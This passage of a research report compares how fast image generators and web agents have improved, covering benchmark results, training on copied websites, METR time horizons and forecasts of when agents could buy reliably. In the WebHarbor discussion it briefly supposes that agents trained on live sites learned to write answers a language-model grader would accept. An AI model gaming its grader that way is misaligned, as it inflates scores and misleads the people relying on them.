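|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 6.5% | 30.4% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| With prompts rewritten by PromptEnhancer-32B | 15.1% | 15.2% | 26.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| With prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 55.8% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code | 40.5% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 40.8% | 26.7% |

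Using GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the prompts more than doubled the overall score without any change to the image generator. Most of the extra successes came on tasks that required working something out before drawing. In the dice task, a language model can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and write them into the prompt, so the generator only has to draw the dice. GPT-Image-2.5 could therefore draw many pictures that it could not plan. Rewriting alone was not enough, since PromptEnhancer-32B also rewrote the prompts but barely changed the overall score.

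Better planning did not improve every score. Spatial reasoning fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, a difference of only about five pictures, since each area had about 90 prompts. With GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 came within three points of GPT-6 Astra on hidden calculation but remained more than 16 points behind on quantity and precision. Much of the difficulty with exact numbers therefore comes from the drawing. A program can draw 23 dice by repeating the same instruction 23 times.

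GPT-6 Astra, a language model that writes code, has the highest score on this test of image generation, though its internet access may have helped with questions about the world. Its pictures scored lower for appearance, with an average of 4.61 out of 10 from GPT-4.1, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

Checking a finished picture can help as much as planning it. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that turns the prompt into a list of requirements, checks each picture against the list, and then either edits the faulty part or starts again. The system raised the Soft-TIFA score on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5% without changing the image generator, using an average of 13.6 generations or edits per prompt. Making 32 pictures and keeping the one with the highest overall match to the prompt reached only 41.6%, so most of the gain came from knowing which requirement had failed.

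These experiments show that language models can raise an image generator's scores considerably. They don't show how much of the improvement between commercial releases came from language models, because the developers may also have changed the data, the design and the amount of training.

### Whether the claim holds

How much image generators have improved depends mainly on how many things have to be right at once. Each row of the table compares an older model with a newer one on the same test, using the same kind of grader.

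| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, judged by people (GenEval) | Stable Diffusion 2.1: 42.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: 93.1% |
| Prompts with 3–10 elements, judged by people (GenEval 2) | Stable Diffusion 2.1: 2.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: 31.0% |
| Exam diagrams, strict score (GenExam) | GPT-Image-1: 13.1% | GPT-Image-2: 74.6% |
| Hardest prompts, strict score (GenOlympiad) | GPT-Image-1: 5.2% | GPT-Image-2.5: 14.9% |

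Image generators have clearly improved quickly on short prompts and exam diagrams. They have also improved quickly on prompts with several elements, although in 2025 the best models still got most of those wrong. On GenOlympiad, OpenAI's models have nearly tripled their score but still fail about 85% of the prompts, so whether that counts as quick improvement depends on whether one looks at the relative gain in score or the share of prompts they still fail. Arena ratings show improvement only in the sense that people prefer the newer pictures.

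Image generators are now nearly perfect only for requests with one or two objects and a few simple attributes, which are the requests the early tests contained.

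## Why the two kinds of system progressed at different speeds

Between 2023 and 2025, image generators' failure rate on short prompts fell from about 40% to under 10%. In the spring of 2026, the best agent in ClawBench failed at two thirds of its orders, bookings and applications on live websites. Six explanations could account for the difference: online tasks take many dependent steps, agents get little automatic feedback, recordings of these tasks are scarce, mistakes are hard to undo, websites change or refuse agents, and graders have been stricter with agents than with pictures. Several of these could be true at once, but each leads to a prediction that researchers can test.

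### Length

If agents failed mainly because small errors build up over many steps, they should do worse on longer tasks in every kind of work.

Longer tasks are harder. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents harder versions of Sierra's banking test and of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. Leading models averaged 27 to 44 tool calls per task on the original AutomationBench and 56 to 61 on the harder version. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 59.2% to 26.3%, and the seven models tested lost between 11 and 38 points.

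The harder tasks are longer and also involve more services. In the banking test, the average number of calls rose only from 23–32 to 27–36, yet Qwen 3.8 Max's score fell from 55.2% to 29.6%. Even if its calls rose by 57%, the most those ranges allow, the formula p^n would predict a score of about 39%.

Coding agents are stronger evidence that online transactions are hard mainly for some reason other than their length. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, far longer than booking a flight takes.

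### Practice with automatic checks

A coding agent can run a program's tests in seconds, and its developers can use the result as a reward in reinforcement learning. Developers of image generators can collect votes on which images people prefer. Feedback on purchases is harder to get, because developers can't let an agent place thousands of real orders for practice, and a confirmation page doesn't prove that the order was right. If feedback explains the difference in progress, agents should improve quickly once they can practise transactions and have a program check the results.

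Researchers who train web agents often give this explanation. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) write that visual web tasks "often lack unambiguous success signals" and that practice runs are slower in a browser than in text. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) write that real websites are "unsafe to explore, hard to reset, and rarely provide verifiable feedback".

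Chae and colleagues therefore built copies of websites. A coding agent received screenshots of a site and wrote a working imitation with its own database, at an average cost of $3.60. A language model then wrote tasks for the copy, each with a small program to check the result. In one task, a web agent has to sort apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and name the cheapest. The checking program runs the same search directly in the database and compares the answers.

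The researchers trained small models on only the successful runs from 97 copied sites. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7.9% to 13.9% on WebArena-Lite, whose websites were not in the training data. People reviewed a small sample and found that the automatic checks were right for only 76% of tasks.

Other groups have built much larger training environments. *EnvSched* (2026) lists one collection of 191 simulated services and another of 1,000. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents on thousands of websites, some replayed from recorded network traffic and some written by a language model. *MintAct* (2026) used model-written sites for 10,000 practice tasks, partly because bot checks cannot interrupt an agent on a local copy. The quality of the tasks and rewards also matters. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents learned less when the researchers stopped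 checking that each task was feasible or stopped rewarding intermediate progress.

*WebHarbor* (2026) provides the most direct comparison between training on copies of websites and training on live ones. Over five months, 57 volunteers and their coding agents built copies of 153 websites. The researchers took a small model that had already learned from demonstrations and trained it on the copies with reinforcement learning. An earlier team had trained the same starting model on live websites with the same method. In both cases, GPT-4.1 determined the reward by judging the agent's final answer.

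| Test and grader | Before practice | After practice on live sites | After practice on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live sites, language model) | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites, language model) | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena (rebuilt sites, program) | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |
| WebHarbor's own test (rebuilt sites, program) | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |

Practice on copies of websites raised the WebVoyager score by 21 points, although the training set contained none of that test's 15 websites. On the two tests where a program checked the result, the gain was under 3 points, or about six tasks on WebArena and three on WebHarbor's own test. Practice on live sites lowered both of those scores. One possible reason is that the agents learned to write answers that a language model would accept. Another is that the live training tasks mostly involved finding information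 and seldom required logging in or changing a record.

The advantage of the copies probably comes from stable websites and more varied tasks, including bookings and account changes. It cannot come from a more exact reward, since GPT-4.1 judged both the copies and the live sites. The live-site scores in the first two columns also come from the earlier team's paper, so the websites may have changed between the runs.

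Dong, Sun and colleagues tested a stricter reward, which their agent earned only if its run passed a program's checks. They first trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on recorded runs, which raised its success on Sierra's banking test from 9.3% to 34.0%. Practicing on just 653 tasks with the stricter reward then raised it to 42.3%. Across seven benchmarks, this practice added an average of only 2.2 points.

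Agents can also improve without exact checks. Bai and colleagues trained an agent on live websites, using success criteria written by GPT-4o. Its success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 tasks from websites that were not in the training data. *DynaWeb* (2026) used model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises partly against a model that predicts how the environment will respond. Its agent scored 38.7% on live WebVoyager sites, compared with 32.6% for an earlier method. Practice helps web agents, but these results don't show how much of the benefit depends on exact automatic checks.

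### Recorded errands

The internet holds vast numbers of pictures with captions or nearby text, but few recordings of people doing errands, because an online order usually leaves a receipt and not the searches and clicks that led to it. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* that "multi-step tool interactions are scarce in internet text". If scarce data held agents back, training on recordings of errands should help them a great deal, especially with tasks that change records.

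Researchers now make most such recordings with AI agents instead of people. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnything*, built copies of 244 websites automatically and trained a small Qwen model on 5,856 runs recorded on such copies. They then tested it on WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena:

- On tasks that change something on the site, success rose from 10.5% to 42.0%.
- On tasks that require finding a particular page, it rose from 22.2% to 40.7%.
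- On tasks that ask for information, it fell from 20.8% to 12.0%.

The fall was at least partly due to how the answers were formatted. When Xie and colleagues rescored the same answers ignoring formatting, the trained model scored 32.3% on information tasks. They did not rescore the untrained model this way, so the true change on these tasks is unknown.

The large gain on tasks that change records fits the data explanation well and suggests that small models did badly on these tasks partly because they had seen so few examples.

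A large number of recordings is not enough to make an agent reliable. Szot and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on an NVIDIA dataset of 335,000 runs in which a language model had made up the tools' replies. On the harder part of AppWorld, a test of errands across nine simulated phone and computer apps, the model's success rate fell from 26.4% to 20.8%. When the team trained the same model on recordings from 64 other simulated apps, none of them from AppWorld and all with working code and databases, its success rate reached 77.0%.

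Szot and colleagues trained 849 models on different mixtures to find out what made the better recordings useful. With a few hundred tasks, concentrating on eight apps worked best. With 4,096 tasks or more, spreading them over all 64 apps worked better. In large training sets, repeating a request with different database records also helped, because the agent had to look at the records instead of memorising a routine.

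Other studies of synthetic recordings had similar results. *SynthAgent* (2025) found that earlier methods often produced tasks that referred to things not on the website, and runs full of unnecessary or mistaken steps. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on tools simulated by a language model and saw gains on several tests, including some with real services.

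Data and feedback are hard to separate in these studies. Szot and colleagues could collect good recordings only because a program checked every run and discarded the failures. An automatic check that is easy to run can therefore improve an agent twice, first by selecting training examples and later by rewarding successful practice.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An unreliable image generator is more useful than an equally unreliable booking agent because users can regenerate a bad picture, but this doesn't explain why one success rate would rise faster than the other.

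Users' tolerance for errors might affect the rate of progress indirectly. A company can release an imperfect image generator and learn from which images users keep, whereas an agent that orders the wrong goods drives users away before the company has learned much. None of these studies measures that effect.

Coding agents have improved quickly even though a single wrong character can break a program. A programmer can run the tests, see the failure and restore the earlier version. A low tolerance for errors therefore seems to slow progress mainly when mistakes are also hard to notice or reverse. Training on copied websites removes much of this difficulty, since the software behind WebHarbor can restore a site to its original state in about seven seconds.

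### Websites that change or refuse agents

If changing websites and blocked access were the main obstacle, the same agents should do much better on stable copies of the same websites.

*WebHarbor* found that bot detection blocked about 38% of tasks in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, and that changes to websites had made 22% of tasks in the WebVoyager benchmark outdated. Four AI agents scored between 4 and 19 percentage points higher on copies of WebVoyager's websites than on the live ones. GPT-5.1 gained the most, from 55.9% to 74.7%.

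Some of that gain probably comes from the copies being simpler than the originals. The WebHarbor researchers replaced some interactive maps and live data with fixed content. Xie and colleagues ran 30 tests of functions such as search and forms on five of the WebHarbor copies, and 23 passed.

Even when a site allows an agent, shopping and travel tasks can be harder than looking things up. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a verified record of its progress through a task. The agent did best at finding information and worse at shopping, travel and entertainment. The researchers attribute the weaker results to pop-ups, moving page elements and procedures that differ from site to site.

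Bot checks, pop-ups and changing pages explain many of the failures in real online shops, but Qwen 3.8 Max still fails about 45% of tasks in Sierra's simulated bank, which has none of these obstacles.

### Strict and lenient scores in both domains

If the contrast came mainly from scoring, it should shrink when graders score both kinds of system the same way. OpenAI makes both, so its models allow a fairly close comparison. Under strict scoring, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9% on GenOlympiad and GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% on *OSWorld 2.0*. With partial credit, they scored 29.6% and 49.5% respectively.

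Under strict scoring, the image generator and the agent are almost level. Comparing the image generator's partial score with the agent's strict score would put the image generator 17 points ahead, while the reverse comparison would put the agent 35 points ahead. The gap here therefore depends far more on which scores are compared than on the domain.

These figures come from two deliberately difficult tests at about the same time, so they don't show which kind of system improved faster. The best available comparison of their progress uses older and newer OpenAI models under strict scoring. On GenExam's diagrams, the score rose from 13.1% with GPT-Image-1 in 2025 to 74.6% with GPT-Image-2 in 2026. On the 306 tasks in WebHarbor's test, it rose from 26.4% with GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to 86.7% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The gains are similar, at 61.5 and 60.3 points,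 although the agents took a few months longer.

This is good evidence against the idea that agents in general improve slowly. It is weaker evidence about purchases, because only about 36% of the tasks in WebHarbor's full collection change a record, and only 13% are transactions or bookings. The researchers also left out tasks that their two graders often disagreed on, which probably removed some of the more ambiguous ones.

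The software around the model also affects how quickly agents appear to improve. With only mouse and keyboard actions, GPT-5.5 scored 26.9%, barely more than GPT-4.1. In OpenCode, a coding agent to which the researchers added browser tools, it scored 79.7%, which is most of the way from GPT-4.1's score to GPT-6 Astra's.

### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Prediction | Supporting result | Contrary result |
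|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Success falls as tasks need more steps, in every kind of work | Seven models lost 11 to 38 points on longer office workflows (Dong, Sun and colleagues) | Coding agents complete tasks that take people many hours |
| Feedback | Agents improve quickly once they can practise with automatic checks | Practice with strict checks raised a banking score from 34.0% to 42.3% (Dong, Sun and colleagues) | Practice on copied sites added under 3 points where a program checked the result (*WebHarbor*) |
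| Data | Recordings of errands raise success on unfamiliar websites | Success on tasks that change records rose from 10.5% to 42.0% (Xie and colleagues) | A set of 335,000 simulated runs made one model worse (Szot and colleagues) |
| Tolerance | Progress is slow wherever one mistake ruins the result | Image generators still fail most prompts with many exact requirements | Coding agents improved quickly although small mistakes break programs |
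| Environment | The same agents do much better on stable copies of websites | Four agents scored 4 to 19 points higher on copies (*WebHarbor*) | The best model still fails 45% of tasks at a simulated bank (Dong, Sun and colleagues) |
| Scoring | The contrast shrinks when graders treat both domains alike | OpenAI's strict scores rose about 60 points in each domain | ClawBench's judge accepted different routes to the same result, and the best agent still passed only 33% |

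Length alone is the weakest of the six explanations, because of the coding results. Feedback and data together are the best-supported reasons why agents could improve in 2026. Scoring explains much of why image generators looked so far ahead. The environment matters most for purchases from real shops.

### Is the gap real?

Recent scores under strict grading are the basis for arguing that the gap is closing, or that it was largely due to how it was measured. *WebHarbor* says that GPT-6 Astra's result indicates "saturation for frontier models". (Its text says that Astra exceeds 95% with both graders, but its results table gives 86.7% for the program and 95.4% for the AI judge.) The best score on Sierra's banking test was 25.5% in March 2026, and by November Dong, Sun and colleagues listed a score of 55.2%. Meanwhile, image generators still fail most of the hardest prompts when every detail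 has to be right.

The argument that the gap is real depends on harder tasks and real websites. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues contrasted AI's photorealistic images with its performance on longer workflows. Dong, Sun and colleagues conclude from their longer tests that "even frontier models still struggle on these tasks". The WebHarbor researchers warn that a strong result on their copies of websites "does not guarantee equivalent performance or safe behavior on live websites".

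Scores on rebuilt sites show that agents' skills have improved about as fast as image generators' skills on a comparably strict test. But a shopper also needs the agent to get into the online shop and avoid irreversible mistakes, and changing the scoring does not remove those difficulties.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies varies all six factors at once. An experiment that did so could start with a single base model and train four versions of it, with and without recorded errands, and with and without practice on automatically checked tasks. Researchers would then test each version under eight conditions, which combine:

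- short tasks or long ones
- a chance to undo mistakes, or none
- stable copies of websites, or copies that change and sometimes block the agent

That makes 32 combinations of training and test. Scoring needs no extra runs, because graders can give every run both a strict and a partial score.

A matching experiment on images would vary the number of requirements in a prompt, the amount of precisely captioned training data, the use of automatic checks or preference votes as feedback, and the chance to redraw. Websites that change or block agents have no obvious counterpart in image generation, so only the errand experiment would vary that factor. The researchers should choose errands and pictures that take skilled people about the same time. They should also repeat both experiments with a base model from a year or two earlier to measure how fast each kind of system improves.

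If scoring is the main explanation, the two domains should show similar gains whenever graders use the same kind of score. If feedback is the main explanation, the versions trained with checks should perform better than the others even on stable sites and short tasks. A large difference in performance between stable and changing copies of the sites would instead point to the environment.

A large laboratory could run the experiment. Szot and colleagues at Apple trained 849 models for one study, and the recorded model fees for Xie and colleagues' copies of websites averaged $2.63 per copy.

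## Forecasting progress in one domain from another

A retailer that has seen image generators go from garbled lettering to readable posters in two years might want to know when agents will handle its customers' orders equally well. Past progress in image generation would help predict this only if both tasks can be placed on one scale of difficulty, or if progress in one has usually accompanied progress in the other. Researchers have looked for both common scales and correlations of this kind, though mostly with language models rather than image generators.

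### One ability number for each model

Models from different years rarely take the same tests. An old model scores close to zero on a hard new benchmark, and a new model gets nearly everything right on an easy old one, so neither test can compare them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by estimating one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark:

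score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a program to find the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best reproduced them. Two models scored on different benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale, because other models were scored on both benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

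On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year. Epoch AI, where three of the researchers work, applies the same method to newer data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses larger numbers. On that index, GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167.

Capability on this scale correlates closely with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the two using about 60% of the models METR had tested, then checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. They put the equivalent doubling time at around five months, although their equation gives about four.

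Two models with the same capability index could still differ a good deal at reading a shop's web page. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate Epoch analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

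The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. A rise in the index is therefore good evidence that models have improved at what most benchmarks test, but weaker evidence that they have improved at buying things.

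Image generators are even harder to include, because the method needs models with scores on both image and agent tests. Image generators cannot book flights, and few people ask booking agents to draw. GPT-6 Astra is a rare exception, since it has drawn pictures by writing code and has also operated a computer, but one model is far too few to place GenEval and τ-bench on the same scale.

### Time horizons outside software

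Human working time is another common scale. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long their tasks take people, and calculated the 50% time horizon that would produce each model's published score. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, a figure that many later papers quote. But they were growing at a similar rate, which left computer use about two years behind.

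Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the OECD, list METR's estimates by domain:

| Domain and benchmark | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions (GPQA Diamond) | 741 minutes | 2.5 months |
| Software (METR's own tasks) | 137 minutes | 7 months |
| Mathematics (Mock AIME) | 119 minutes | 2.9 months |
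| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | 93 minutes | 20 months |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 2.5 minutes | 5 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 1.8 minutes | 4 months |
| Simulated robotics (RLBench) | 1.8 minutes | 6 months |

The table makes computer use look as though it was catching up with software. However, the seven months for software describes 2019 to 2025, and METR's figure for software since 2024 was about four months, the same as for OSWorld. (The OECD paper's text also gives GPT-5's software horizon as 217 minutes. METR's figure was 2 hours 17 minutes, which is the 137 minutes in the table.)

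METR describes the result for any single benchmark as fairly noisy. For OSWorld it had only overall scores, so it assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as in software. It also had to use the length of recorded demonstrations to estimate how long the tasks take people. OSWorld's creators had found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures in the examples they examined. This might explain a low score on OSWorld, but METR noted that it would not explain the low scores on WebArena.

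In some domains, the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its difficulty for a model. METR found that questions about longer videos were barely harder for models, so it left video out of its main comparison. Image generation probably has the same problem. A detailed oil painting takes a person far longer than a row of 23 dice, but the dice are harder for an image generator to get exactly right. A forecaster therefore has no sensible time horizon for image generators to compare with the one for agents.

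### A newer estimate for computer use

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from November, still repeats the 2025 ratio of 40 to 100 times. A newer estimate needs a benchmark that reports both recent scores and human times. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that few benchmarks report both.

*OSWorld 2.0* is one that does. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks on a corrected version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. It completed 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, where the median is about 96 minutes. If every task had the median length, a logistic curve through those two results would be

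success = 1 / (1 + (t/16.5)^0.77)

with t in minutes. The model's 50% horizon for computer use would then be about 16.5 minutes in June 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon of 12 hours is about 44 times as long as the 16.5-minute horizon from June 2026. METR's figure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, or 58 times as long. Both ratios fall within METR's 2025 range. The growth rate has also persisted. The shorter horizon rose from 1.8 minutes in March 2025 to 16.5 minutes in June 2026, which is 3.2 doublings in 15 months, or one every 4.7 months.

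This is a rough estimate from two points. The harder benchmark's tasks also include changing instructions and hidden information, so they differ from the old ones in more than length. The curve predicts 39% success on a 30-minute task, but Claude Opus 4.7, a slightly weaker model, completed under a quarter of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. Fitting a curve of the same shape to that result would give a horizon of only about six minutes, and software horizons would then be more than 100 times as long.

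The software figure is uncertain too. METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026 with a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In September the tracker had no figures for newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR launches six runs of each task and has people review suspicious successes, which usually takes one to two weeks per model. Anyone forecasting web agents from software agents now has a lower bound for software, and it is at least six months old.

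### How independent the measurements are

The OECD's table and the papers that repeat the 2025 ratio agree with METR because they use METR's data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public records up to August 2026, and concluded that the records could not support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. He instead audited 62 AI systems and 71 quantitative results. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the results, or 73%.

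Relying on one programme is a problem if its tasks or methods favour some models, because repeating its figures will not reveal the bias. Costa argues that 52 measurements from one set of tasks are not 52 independent confirmations, though he does not claim that METR's figures are wrong. The 73% covers only the records he selected, partly for their data on computing power and METR's horizons, not all AI evaluation.

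Missing data also prevent forecasters from explaining the trend. Only seven of Costa's systems had both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate computing power for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and METR had not published a horizon for any of the 35 open ones. A forecaster who expects investment in computing to slow therefore has seven systems from which to estimate the effect on horizons.

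Even the doubling time depends on which version of the test a forecaster uses. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both its original suite and the enlarged one. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the original suite, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the enlarged one. By that estimate, a seven-month doubling time on the original suite would become 5.8 months on the enlarged one without any change in the models. Seven models are too few to establish the exact relationship, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

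METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as its earlier estimate. METR had not run its oldest models on the enlarged suite, so it kept their old values. For models released since 2024, the enlarged suite gave a doubling time of 89 days.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends these trends to tasks that take a person a working week, month or year. It gives a range of dates for each by refitting the line to different samples of models. The paper notes that this range reflects differences between the selected models but leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks. It presents the dates as what follows if the trend continues, not as a forecast of when AI will replace products. Applying the trend to web purchases would add the uncertainty of moving from one domain to another.

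### Forecasts that have come due

The best check on such methods is how earlier forecasts turned out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A few resolved forecasts do concern images and computer use.

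In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to combine the parts of a scene correctly within three years. The bet used five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A generator would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least three prompts each had at least one picture that was right in every detail.

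Three months later he announced that Google's Imagen had already won him the bet. Many readers disagreed that the pictures were right, professional raters agreed with those readers, and he withdrew the claim. He did win in 2025, with the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT that March. His forecast was correct, but he had misread the early evidence by counting nearly right pictures as right, much as a partial score gives credit for a nearly correct result.

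The terms were also easier than they sound, because only one of ten pictures had to pass the strict check. A generator that draws a scene correctly 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten attempts. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would complete a booking correctly.

Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. It described the agents of mid-2025 as "stumbling", able to order a burrito on a delivery app but too unreliable for wide use. That was a fair description of Operator and its competitors. The scenario was too optimistic about progress on the OSWorld benchmark, predicting that agents would score 65% by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, from the same year, reported a score of a little over 40% for the best systems. When its authors graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for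 2025 early the next year, they found that progress across all the quantities they had forecast was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

Forecasts often underestimate progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that its median expert appeared to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that extending a straight line through capability scores up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They chose that date as an especially hard test because the first reasoning models came out just afterwards.

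The OECD paper allows a further check. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and described four scenarios for 2030, without giving probabilities:

- Progress stalls, and horizons level off at double their current length.
- Progress slows, and each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- Progress continues at the current rate.
- Progress accelerates, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

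The stalling scenario implies a software horizon of no more than about four and a half hours, or 274 minutes. In February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which a correction in March reduced to about 12. Part of the difference comes from METR's enlarged task suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. But 12 hours is still more than three times 214 minutes, and only six months separated the two models. Progress could stall later at a higher level, but software progress in the first months was faster than in any of the four scenarios.

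| Forecast | Domain | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's bet, 2022 | Images | None on the three-year forecast |
| Alexander's claim of victory, 2022 | Images | Over two years too early |
| AI 2027's score for mid-2025 | Computer use | Too optimistic |
| METR's growth rate, 2025 | Computer use | Small, on a rough estimate |
| Extrapolation from September 2024 (Ho and colleagues) | Mostly language and reasoning | Slightly too pessimistic |
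| The OECD's four scenarios, first months | Software | Too pessimistic |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | AI benchmarks | Too pessimistic |

These cases are too few and too different to give a meaningful average error. They are evidence against a simple correction, such as making every predicted date earlier because experts have been too cautious. That correction would have made the OSWorld forecast in AI 2027 less accurate.

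### When could an agent buy reliably?

Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to compare products and place an order online, and a company wants an agent that gets 99% of such orders right. A simple forecast starts from METR's ratio for computer use and the 12-hour software horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model.

1. If web tasks have horizons 50 times shorter than software, the agent's 50% horizon on the web is 14.4 minutes.
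2. Under a constant hazard, 99% success requires a 50% horizon about 69 times as long as the task. For a 20-minute purchase that is 23 hours.
3. Going from 14.4 minutes to 23 hours is an increase of 96 times, or 6.6 doublings.
4. At four months per doubling this takes 26 months, until April 2028. At seven months it takes 46 months, until December 2029.

The newer estimate for computer use makes the division by 50 unnecessary. Starting from 16.5 minutes in June 2026, the agent needs 6.4 doublings, which would take until August 2028 at four months per doubling or March 2030 at seven. These dates are close to the earlier ones because dividing by 50 gave a similar starting point of 14.4 minutes.

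The other assumptions can move the date much further. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5-minute horizon, 20-minute purchase, 99% success, constant hazard | 6.4 | 26 months | 45 months |
| Starting horizon a third as long | 8.0 | 32 months | 56 months |
| Purchase takes a person 5 minutes | 4.4 | 18 months | 31 months |
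| 90% success is enough | 3.0 | 12 months | 21 months |
| 99.9% success is necessary | 9.7 | 39 months | 68 months |
| Logistic curve through the two OSWorld results | 8.9 | 36 months | 62 months |
| Logistic curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's | 11.6 | 46 months | 81 months |

At the faster rate, agents would reach 90% reliability in about a year and 99% in more than two. Which level a company needs is a business decision that it can't make by studying the trend.

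The shape of the curve matters almost as much and is harder to determine. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original version of METR's time-horizon paper, found roughly a fifth. In METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5, it was less than a tenth. A flatter curve means that failures on short tasks remain common for longer, which delays 99% success by years.

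METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, so the starting point for that trend is unknown. In work that Zhao cites, Moss found that accounting for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. An error of that size in the starting point equals 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate.

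The doubling time could also lie outside the table's two columns. The first row would take about 19 months at METR's 89-day doubling time, but more than ten years at the 20 months METR estimated for Tesla's self-driving software. Driving may be a poor guide to shopping, but the Tesla estimate suggests that a system can improve slowly when it has to deal with conditions its developers do not control.

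The rate of progress may also change. If the first doubling takes four months and the later ones follow the OECD's assumptions, the agent reaches a 99% success rate on a 20-minute purchase after about 20 months if progress accelerates and 58 months if it slows. If its horizon doubles once more and then stops growing, its success rate levels off at about 66%.

A forecast from these data should therefore be a range of several years, with August 2028 towards the early end. It applies to purchases on websites that admit agents and resemble the ones in OSWorld. Buying from a shop that accepts orders through a commerce protocol could be easier, because the agent would not have to find and click buttons on a page, and the starting horizon might be much longer.

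### What carries over between domains

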